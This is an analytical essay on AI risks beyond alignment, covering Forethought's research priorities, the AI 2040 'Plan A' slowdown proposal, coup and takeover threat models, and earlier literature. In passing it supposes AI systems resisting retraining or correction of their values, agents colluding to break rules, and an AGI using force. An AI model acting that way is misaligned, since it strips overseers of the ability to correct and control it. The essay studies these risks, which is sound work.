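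There are good reasons to worry that problems other than alignment are less tractable. Most people already want to survive. Forethought calculates that Americans would in theory pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of everyone in the country dying, based on the US government's value of about $10 million for preventing a death. Few people feel that strongly about what happens to other galaxies, so the use of those galaxies is more neglected, but it is also harder to win support for rules about it. A company can pay for alignment research on its own, whereas rules for AI rights or space usually need legislation or international agreement.

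New fields also take years to produce results, so Forethought thinks work on its more neglected topics looks better if AGI is at least three years away. But preventing AI takeover looked just as hopeless a decade ago, when there were almost no places to work on it or donate to. Forethought's researchers say they were sceptical then, and were wrong. They now expect foundational research and new organisations to open up the neglected topics in the same way.

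Forethought expects personal fit to decide many career choices, because the ideal mix includes plenty of both alignment and other work. A good machine learning engineer who would be a mediocre space lawyer should probably stay in alignment, even if space law is more neglected.

### When one solution makes another problem worse

Some policies help with one problem and harm another, so deciding how to divide the money doesn't settle every choice. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a single AGI project. Suppose that if developers race, there is a 30% chance of AI takeover and, if that doesn't happen, a 10% chance that somebody uses aligned AI to seize power. Things then go well in 63% of cases (0.7 × 0.9). A single project might cut the first risk to 20% but raise the second to 25%, which leaves 60% (0.8 × 0.75). Someone who considered only AI takeover would choose the single project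 and slightly reduce the overall chance that things go well.

The outcome depends on who controls the project. If outside checks cut the risk of a power grab to 15%, the single project would be the better option, at 68%. These numbers are invented, but Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* favours designs that could provide such checks. In one, a single country leads but several of its companies hold the power. The others are a project led by a coalition of democracies and a fully global project.

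Temporary rules could also help. The countries behind Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements, opened talks on permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Forethought says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the US to join. An AGI project could start the same way, but a deadline for renegotiating would protect the junior partners only if they could still enforce it once the project had built superintelligence.

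Giving AI systems rights creates a different conflict with alignment. A right to be paid would slow the intelligence explosion by making research more expensive, and it would give an AI less reason to seize power. But if the law also let an AI refuse retraining, an AI that had picked up a dangerous goal could legally keep it. A right to honest treatment might rule out tests that deceive a model into thinking nobody is watching, which could be among the best ways to discover such a goal. Protection from cruelty seems much easier to combine with alignment than a right to refuse retraining.

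Two goals within alignment, keeping AI correctable and giving it good values, can also conflict. An AI that always lets its developers correct it could end up serving a dictator. One with firm values of its own might refuse, but if those values were slightly wrong, it could resist attempts to fix them. Forethought thinks that people who care about the quality of the future should give good values higher priority, but accepts that this may involve major trade-offs with correctability.

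### Measures that help with several problems

Other measures make several problems easier at once. Forethought suggests a model in which the value of the future is the product of people's scores on separate challenges. If there are four challenges and people score 50% on each, the result is $0.5^4$, or about 6%. Raising one score to 60% adds 1.25 percentage points. A measure that helps with all four, such as better advice for the officials who deal with them, would add 6.7 points if it raised every score to 60%.

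Forethought acknowledges that the same model can favour concentrating power in one person. Suppose one ruler made every decision, with a 40% chance of getting all four challenges right and a 60% chance of getting all four wrong. The chance of success on each challenge would be lower than before, but the expected result would rise from 6% to 40%. Forethought warns against acting on this, partly because people who want power for good purposes may use it less nobly than they expect. The model also assumes that the ruler is chosen for good judgement, but the winner of a race for power would be whoever is best at gaining it.

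Slowing the intelligence explosion would give people more time for nearly all the challenges. According to Forethought, the main obstacles are that each country may fear the other will secretly speed up, and that laws can't easily stop improvements in software. Its main reason for hope is that people in power would probably prefer a slower pace, because an economy that doubled every six months could displace them. It adds that spies would probably notice if either country broke an agreement, so each could keep cooperating as long as the other did. This cooperation would last only while neither country could win permanently by cheating once, and a fast enough feedback loop in software improvements might make that possible.

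Ways of slowing down also differ in who gains power. One option is for the US to build a large lead and then use it to slow down safely, but that lead would make a coup in the US more dangerous. Another is to help competitors catch up, so that nobody has enough of a lead to dominate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a third option, which is to start the explosion earlier and stretch it out. Finding better algorithms now would leave fewer improvements for AI to make later, so progress would peak at a lower speed. But nobody knows how capable AI has to be before the software loop sustains itself, so using up the easy improvements early could itself set off a fast explosion.

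### Plan A

The most detailed recent proposal uses the second option, letting competitors catch up. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 9 July 2026) presents Plan A, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, as a recommendation, not a prediction. The same research group, the AI Futures Project, published the earlier scenario *AI 2027*, which ended in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

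Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, ranks the problems in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast from 80,000 Hours. He puts loss of control first, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, mass unemployment and misuse by small groups. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the present race continues. But his group's plan, *AI 2040*, also addresses concentration of power. It argues that even if companies aligned their systems, a tiny group might control the world's only superintelligences for some months and be able to take over the world.

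In the scenario, the US and China make a deal in 2029, a year before companies would have fully automated AI research. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, explains how the deal would work without the two countries trusting each other. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, then use customer records and other evidence to find about 98.5% of the existing ones. Each country moves its chips to licensed data centres that the other can inspect.

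Developers then have to publish their research, including how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private. This is supposed to help with both of Kokotajlo's main worries, because outsiders could find unsafe methods and see which values a company was giving its AI. Publication would also let dozens of companies around the world catch up, so no single one could dominate. In the mid-2030s, when AI can outperform top human experts, the countries stop advancing AI for a time and use huge numbers of these systems for alignment research.

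The two countries also prepare for the deal to fail. By then they would have many more chips, so a new race would be faster than the one they stopped. Each country would therefore give the other a way to destroy its new data centres, such as a remote kill switch. They could also put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that neither country would have to bomb the other's home territory to destroy them.

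Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's argument that a slower pace would ease several problems at once, including loss of control, concentrated power, unemployment and governments' lack of time to make policy. Even at the slower pace, economies could double in size every year, growing about a thousandfold in a decade. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group is "not exactly de-growthers". In the group's scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and most people depend on a citizens' dividend. Alignment researchers would gain the most from the delay, but legislators would still face enormous changes between elections.

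Some of the plan's goals also conflict. A reader of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, objected that people might use published techniques to make already downloadable models dangerously capable. This would worsen the problem Kokotajlo ranks lowest in order to ease the two he ranks highest, and a single engineered pandemic could outweigh the benefit.

Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, but *Introducing Plan A* gives three reasons for ending it within a decade or two. Treaties often collapse, and the last American–Russian nuclear arms treaty expired in 2026. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might be able to start its own intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Hardware and algorithms would also keep improving until somebody could train a dangerous AI on a few scattered computers.

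Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A will happen. If it does, he still sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. If the risk would otherwise be 60%, adopting the plan would cut it by 45 percentage points, so each percentage point added to the chance that governments adopt it would reduce the overall risk by 0.45 points. A campaign that slightly raised the chance of adoption could therefore be very valuable, but only if a failed campaign didn't make more modest agreements harder to reach.

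The biggest obstacle is probably political. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the terms most attractive to China, such as access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. China would object to a deal that kept America's lead, because it would see the deal as containment. Better inspection can show whether a country is keeping its promises, but the two countries would still disagree about which should be ahead.

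Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He says China's progress relies largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. One possible rule would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and no more than 20% for research.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are less sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, but they propose a similar fallback. If automated research crossed a danger threshold, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading existing AI faster. They also want to avoid regulation that officials could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. Kokotajlo's 80% rule might avoid this, since it would apply to every company. But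 inspectors would need to distinguish research from serving customers, which could be difficult when a company uses its own AI more than any customer does.

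## Whether the argument is new

The problems beyond alignment deserve more or less additional effort depending partly on how much attention they have already had. If MacAskill and Moorhouse noticed dangers everybody else had missed, much easy work probably remains. If researchers had listed the same dangers for a decade without doing much about them, either the work is hard or something other than ignorance held it back.

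### Before 2025

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is mainly about what he calls the control problem, which includes alignment. But he also asks whether the first project to build superintelligence could overpower everyone else. He describes an economy where machines work so cheaply that human wages fall below what people need to live, and he warns that a computer could simulate conscious beings and make them suffer.

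Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went further in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018). Besides misaligned AI, the extreme risks he lists include war between great powers and totalitarian rule that lie detection, surveillance and autonomous weapons make very hard to overthrow. He also worries about competition that forces everyone to keep giving up what they value to avoid falling behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this value erosion and credit Dafoe's unpublished notes from 2019.

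The gradual disempowerment argument also has earlier versions. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes AI that keeps getting better at whatever people can measure, such as reported profits, while goals that are hard to measure are neglected and people slowly lose the ability to change course. Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) includes economic displacement and the weakening of human abilities among its risks. They also argue that aligning one AI system with one person doesn't determine what happens when many systems serve many people. Their argument is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' than Christiano's is. Christiano's systems pursue the wrong targets, so better alignment would help, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account people could be disempowered even if every system followed its instructions faithfully.

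Other researchers had already covered the more exotic subjects. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom argued that mass-produced minds could together have moral claims that outweigh those of all living humans, and called for planning before anyone creates such minds. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the best extended discussion of lock-in. They also cite *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, on settling other galaxies, and an earlier post by Beth Barnes on mass persuasion.

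Even the slogan was familiar by early 2023. That January, Alan Chan, an AI governance researcher, published *Alignment is not enough*, which argues that alignment is necessary but not enough for AI to go well. Krueger (2023) recommended the essay and said its point was a common objection among machine learning researchers who worried about advanced AI but were sceptical of alignment. In a talk that December, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger added that safety is expensive, for example when it means keeping a person involved in a system's decisions. He also called safety a common good, which companies have too little incentive to pay for.

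Several of these writers acknowledge how much they borrowed. Finnveden wrote *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024), a Forethought series covering governance, public reasoning, digital minds and cooperation, and said in it that few of the ideas were original to him. Jones says in *alignment is not all you need* that his concerns "are not new", but that he hadn't seen them written down succinctly together.

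### Karnofsky's list and Forethought's

The closest match to MacAskill and Moorhouse's list is Karnofsky's *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* (2023). Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. He lists six issues that people might want to think about now instead of waiting until they arise:

- Misaligned AI is the same problem as AI takeover in the Forethought paper, and the argument is nearly the same.
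- Power imbalances are mostly between countries, because a lead of a few months could mean technology centuries ahead of a rival's. MacAskill and Moorhouse give more space to people who seize their own country. Karnofsky also warns here against spreading dangerous capabilities too widely, which MacAskill and Moorhouse cover separately under destructive technologies.
- Early applications of AI correspond to epistemic disruption. Karnofsky's main example is persuasive AI that causes widespread dysfunction before AI has sped up science.
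- New life forms correspond to digital minds. Karnofsky already asks what should happen to voting if someone can copy a voter billions of times. He also anticipates lock-in, since whoever runs a virtual community could program it to reset whenever the wrong person gains power.
- Persistent policies and norms are not a separate challenge for MacAskill and Moorhouse, but they are the basis of their argument about precedents. Karnofsky suggests that a society that protects animals well before an explosion might still do so afterwards.
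- The speed of development is, for MacAskill and Moorhouse, the cause of most of the challenges, and slowing it is one of their remedies.

Their remaining categories also appear in Karnofsky's essay, though mostly in passing. He touches on competitive pressure in an appendix, where he imagines companies whose digital employees never rest and so outcompete everyone else. He touches on abundance there too, suggesting that very advanced technology could make a good life cheap to provide for everybody. He also allows for unknown unknowns, since he guesses that he has "only scratched the surface". Of the ten categories, only the rules for dividing up space have no real counterpart in the essay.

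Karnofsky even suggests that two equally matched countries could agree in advance to share territory and resources instead of racing for everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that both countries should want such a deal because of risk aversion. They are more cautious than Karnofsky about speed. He thought AI might bring hundreds of years of progress in a few months, while they argue for a century of progress in a decade and show the calculation.

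The larger disagreement is about what anyone can usefully do. Karnofsky wished that more people were thinking about digital minds and early applications, but doubted that anyone could yet say reliably which digital entities should have rights. He was confident of only two broad ideas, that it would be bad for AI systems to defeat humanity and good for good decision-makers to make the key decisions. He added that good decision-makers are hard to identify, because rival companies each say they must build powerful AI before the other.

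Some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals, such as better advice for officials and a temporary limit on interstellar missions, avoid this objection because they don't depend on today's answers. The objection still applies to detailed rules on AI property rights or asteroid claims, where today's best guess could easily be wrong.

### What each challenge has gained

The table gives one early statement of each challenge, not necessarily the first, and the main thing that writing since 2025 has added.

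| Challenge | Early statement | Main addition since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Bostrom, 2014 | Records of real agents breaking rules together, from the Hugging Face investigation |
| Highly destructive technologies | Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, discussed by Karnofsky, 2023 | Nielsen's argument that alignment research can bring the danger closer |
| Concentrated power | Dafoe, 2018 | Specific routes to a coup, with safeguards for each |
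| Value lock-in | Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022 | Little beyond shorter summaries and new examples |
| AI agents and digital minds | Shulman and Bostrom, 2021 | Expert forecasts, company welfare assessments and the first state laws to analyse |
| Space governance | Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013, on feasibility | A shift from whether people could settle space to who would own it |
| New competitive pressures | Dafoe, 2018; Critch and Krueger, 2020 | An account of how losses of influence in the economy, culture and government reinforce one another |
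| Epistemic disruption | Barnes's post on persuasion | Experiments with tens of thousands of people |
| Abundance | Bostrom, 2014, on using superintelligence for everyone's benefit | The intelligence curse, which explains why governments might not share the wealth |
| Unknown unknowns | Karnofsky, 2023 | A stronger case for measures that help with any problem |

Much of the new material is evidence, some of which could not have existed earlier. Nobody could measure how well GPT-4o changes minds before OpenAI built it, so earlier authors had to rely on arguments alone. The additions are smallest for lock-in, where most of the argument still comes from the 2022 paper.

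### The answer to deferral

The all-or-nothing view depends on the idea that aligned superintelligence can handle everything besides alignment, so MacAskill and Moorhouse's section on what people can leave to it may be their best claim to originality. But Chan had answered the same idea two years earlier. He imagines a technology company called Onus announcing an aligned AGI tomorrow, with a certificate that the system will do what Onus intends.

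Chan argues that a body with more democratic legitimacy should eventually take control of the AGI, and that planning for this needs to start right away. One option he suggests is a council of major states whose members each hold part of a secret key, so that the AGI runs only when all of them agree. The council would probably approve cancer research but might not approve military uses. Setting it up would take a long time, but Onus might be only a few months ahead of the next company, and governments and criminals would immediately start trying to take the AGI.

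He then considers the reply that the AGI itself could design the council. He says people would distrust a plan that came from the company and its machine. The AGI could also gain time only by using or threatening force, since the US government could otherwise seize it. A company that used force once would find it easier to justify using it again.

These are strong arguments, and they overlap with MacAskill and Moorhouse's points about slow institutions and closing opportunities. Finnveden had also addressed why people shouldn't leave these issues to future AI systems, in a memo he recommends to readers of his 2024 series. MacAskill and Moorhouse's section on deferral cites neither Chan nor Finnveden, though their paper cites Chan elsewhere, on what goals AI should have. Chan's point about force would have strengthened the section.

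The writings since 2025 are broader than Chan's work, which considers who should control one AGI. They apply the same few tests to many problems and acknowledge that some, such as nanotechnology, can mostly wait. That makes their position easier to use and to criticise. A biologist who expects engineered pathogens to arrive before good defences, or a lawyer who thinks space treaties can wait ten years, could see which of the timing assumptions they accept.

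### Accounts of how to seize power

Earlier writers had said that AI could concentrate power, but they usually left out most of the steps. Chan included more of them than most, in a story about the head of Onus, who asks the AGI for treatments for the 100 deadliest diseases. The AGI succeeds, but health systems are slow to use the treatments, so he has it persuade officials, partly by making a few minor threats. Then he decides that wealth inequality is a major cause of bad health, and gets his preferred candidate into government. After an international crisis, he creates new global institutions. He never means any harm, but by then he has remade much of the world.

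The story explains the temptation well, but gives a legislator little to act on beyond keeping the AGI away from one man. *AI-Enabled Coups* is much more specific. A reader of Dafoe's agenda would already know that automated weapons might help a dictator, but would learn from the 2025 report to ask for a model's training records and a second supplier. This seems the most useful of the recent additions.

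Detail can also make a danger seem more likely than it is. A coup that requires a secret loyalty, a careless audit and an automated army is less probable than a coup of any kind, though the more detailed story is easier to picture. The report is useful mainly for showing where people could intervene, and it has much less information on how often anyone will attempt a coup.

### Organisations and people

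People were already working full-time on these problems before 2025. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (December 2024) summarises an analysis of how people could cause an existential catastrophe, deliberately or through reckless deployment, with AI that isn't acting against them. Forethought now pays researchers to work on subjects such as space governance, and OpenAI has its Strategic Futures team, but some of this newer capacity replaces what researchers lost when Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, in April 2024.

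Many of the same people also appear in both periods. Finnveden co-wrote the lock-in paper in 2022, published his list of projects in January 2024 and co-wrote the report on coups in 2025. In the 2024 series he thanks Moorhouse, Carlsmith, Christiano and Kokotajlo, among others. His governance list, Forethought's *Project Ideas*, includes making the public case for or against explosive growth being likely and risky. MacAskill and Moorhouse published such a case 14 months later.

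This looks more like part of the AI safety field carrying out plans it had already made than an outside correction of the field. Finnveden warned that if this work made a persuasive case for explosive growth, it might encourage people to try to get there faster and before everyone else. The warning also applies to the 2025 paper, and nobody has measured whether that happened.

### Who held the all-or-nothing view

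If hardly anyone believed that alignment would settle everything, MacAskill and Moorhouse are correcting a mistake that few people made. The pieces by Yudkowsky and Barnes that their paper cites are examples of this view only if they support both its claim about what happens if alignment fails and its claim about what happens if alignment succeeds.

Yudkowsky's 2011 paper, which also appeared in a shorter version as *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, is about how human values are far more complicated than they seem. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence without them would produce a worthless future, even by the standards of people who don't insist that the future resemble the human present. This supports the claim about failure well. The claim about success is harder to find in the paper, because Yudkowsky has in mind a system that carries the full range of human values, rather than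 one that simply obeys whoever owns it. A system with those values would, almost by definition, deal well with coups and digital minds.

Barnes's *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* fits even worse. Barnes asks whether the future would be a utopia or a dystopia if humanity avoided extinction, and gives reasons for each. Barnes points out that society currently follows the combined preferences of many people, which are more moderate and more reliably kind than those of a random individual. AI might let a "single sociopath" impose their own preferences instead. It might also make manipulation more effective, and create minds that deserve moral concern but arouse no sympathy. The post therefore listed several of Forethought's challenges years before Forethought did.

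One commenter on the post put the probability of avoiding extinction at 1 if people solve alignment. This is only part of the full view, because humanity could survive without solving every other problem. The reader who told Jones that aligned AI would use the economy for people's benefit came closer, as did other forum commenters who trusted whoever built the first aligned system to use it for the good of all humanity. Few people seem to have defended the full view at length.

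A milder version had more serious supporters. Bostrom says in his preface that controlling superintelligence is probably the last challenge humanity will face, whether or not it succeeds. Near the end of the book, he suggests postponing some of philosophy's oldest questions so that people can concentrate on making sure they have more competent successors to answer them. He was ranking the problems rather than denying that the others exist, and the same book discusses falling wages and simulated minds that suffer.

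Karnofsky states the milder version most clearly. He is broadly comfortable with trying to prevent anything too catastrophic, and expects that the future would then be reasonably likely, though "far from assured", to be good. He argues that life has improved for most people as they have become richer, and that most would like to be generous when it costs them little. Even if companies compete ruthlessly, ordinary people could own them through investment funds and spend the profits on good lives.

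MacAskill's *Better Futures* series challenges this milder view, though partly because it compares the future with the best that people could feasibly achieve, while Karnofsky compares it with the present. A world without poverty or war that allowed a vast number of digital minds to suffer might be better for humans than the present but fall far short of MacAskill's standard.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* shows how demanding the second standard is. If the best futures are a narrow target, many futures that seem wonderful are worth less than 60% of the best one. A 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction would then be better than a guarantee of any of them. This is close to Yudkowsky's claim that a future can lose most of its value if a few things about it are wrong. Yudkowsky applied the claim to the values engineers give an AI, and Forethought also applies it to what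 people choose once AI obeys them.

The all-or-nothing view leaves out whether people would choose well. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks if most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to bring it about. If they would, even a global dictator might have a good chance of producing a mostly great future. Two readers had already debated a similar idea in the comments under Barnes's post, though much less thoroughly. One argued that bad values mostly come from mistakes that reflection would correct. The other worried that people would show loyalty to their group by asking their AIs to lock in their beliefs.

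MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnote about AI governance is right, since Dafoe's agenda and nearly everything else in the table went beyond misalignment. But an outsider could have thought alignment was the whole subject. Center on Long-Term Risk wrote at the end of 2024 that discussions of existential risk from AI had largely focused on alignment, and Karnofsky says his previous several pieces had been about misaligned AI. People who knew about the other problems mostly wrote about misalignment. If they made a mistake, it was in giving the other problems too little attention, and a list of earlier papers isn't enough to rule that out.

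### Ideas and priorities

An idea is new if a careful reader of the earlier work couldn't have found it there. The secret-loyalty scenario and the persuasion experiments probably qualify. Most of the rest is new emphasis, which puts more time, money or authority behind an existing idea. New emphasis can matter more than a new idea. Researchers have known since at least 2018 that automated weapons could protect a dictator, but that knowledge doesn't make anyone safer until someone writes limits on those weapons into a purchasing contract.

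A growing number of papers would be weak evidence that priorities have changed, because a small group can write a lot and the whole field has grown. Suppose 100 people worked on alignment and 10 on the other problems in 2022, and that by 2026 those numbers were 400 and 40. The number working on the other problems would have quadrupled, but their share would still be about 9%. A good count would use the same definitions in both years and include people's time and grants. It would also record where the newcomers had worked before, since recruiting people from alignment leaves fewer working on it, unlike recruiting diplomats or lawyers.

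How organisations present themselves is another weak sign. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* compares people facing advanced AI to hunter-gatherers who suddenly meet epidemics and organised armies, and to pre-industrial people who meet polluting factories and nuclear missiles. The comparison suits a long list of challenges better than a single one. But 80,000 Hours gives career advice, so knowing which jobs its readers take would be more informative.

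Individuals' decisions about what to work on can also show what they consider important. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum post from before 2025, is by someone who believed that people could make AI follow its users' intentions but wasn't sure whether to keep helping them do it. The author worried that many people would then control their own superintelligences. After a discussion with readers, the author concluded that humanity could survive for a while if only a few governments had superintelligences, but not indefinitely unless the systems found new ways to coordinate. If many alignment researchers had changed jobs for this reason since 2025, that would be evidence of a change in priorities, which a reading list can't provide.

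The most convincing evidence would be decisions that required a sacrifice, as Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits for the Pentagon did. But one company's decision doesn't establish a trend, and Anthropic might have done the same if Forethought had never published anything. A funder would make a comparable decision if it now considered a safeguard against coups more valuable and so turned down an alignment project it would have supported in 2022.
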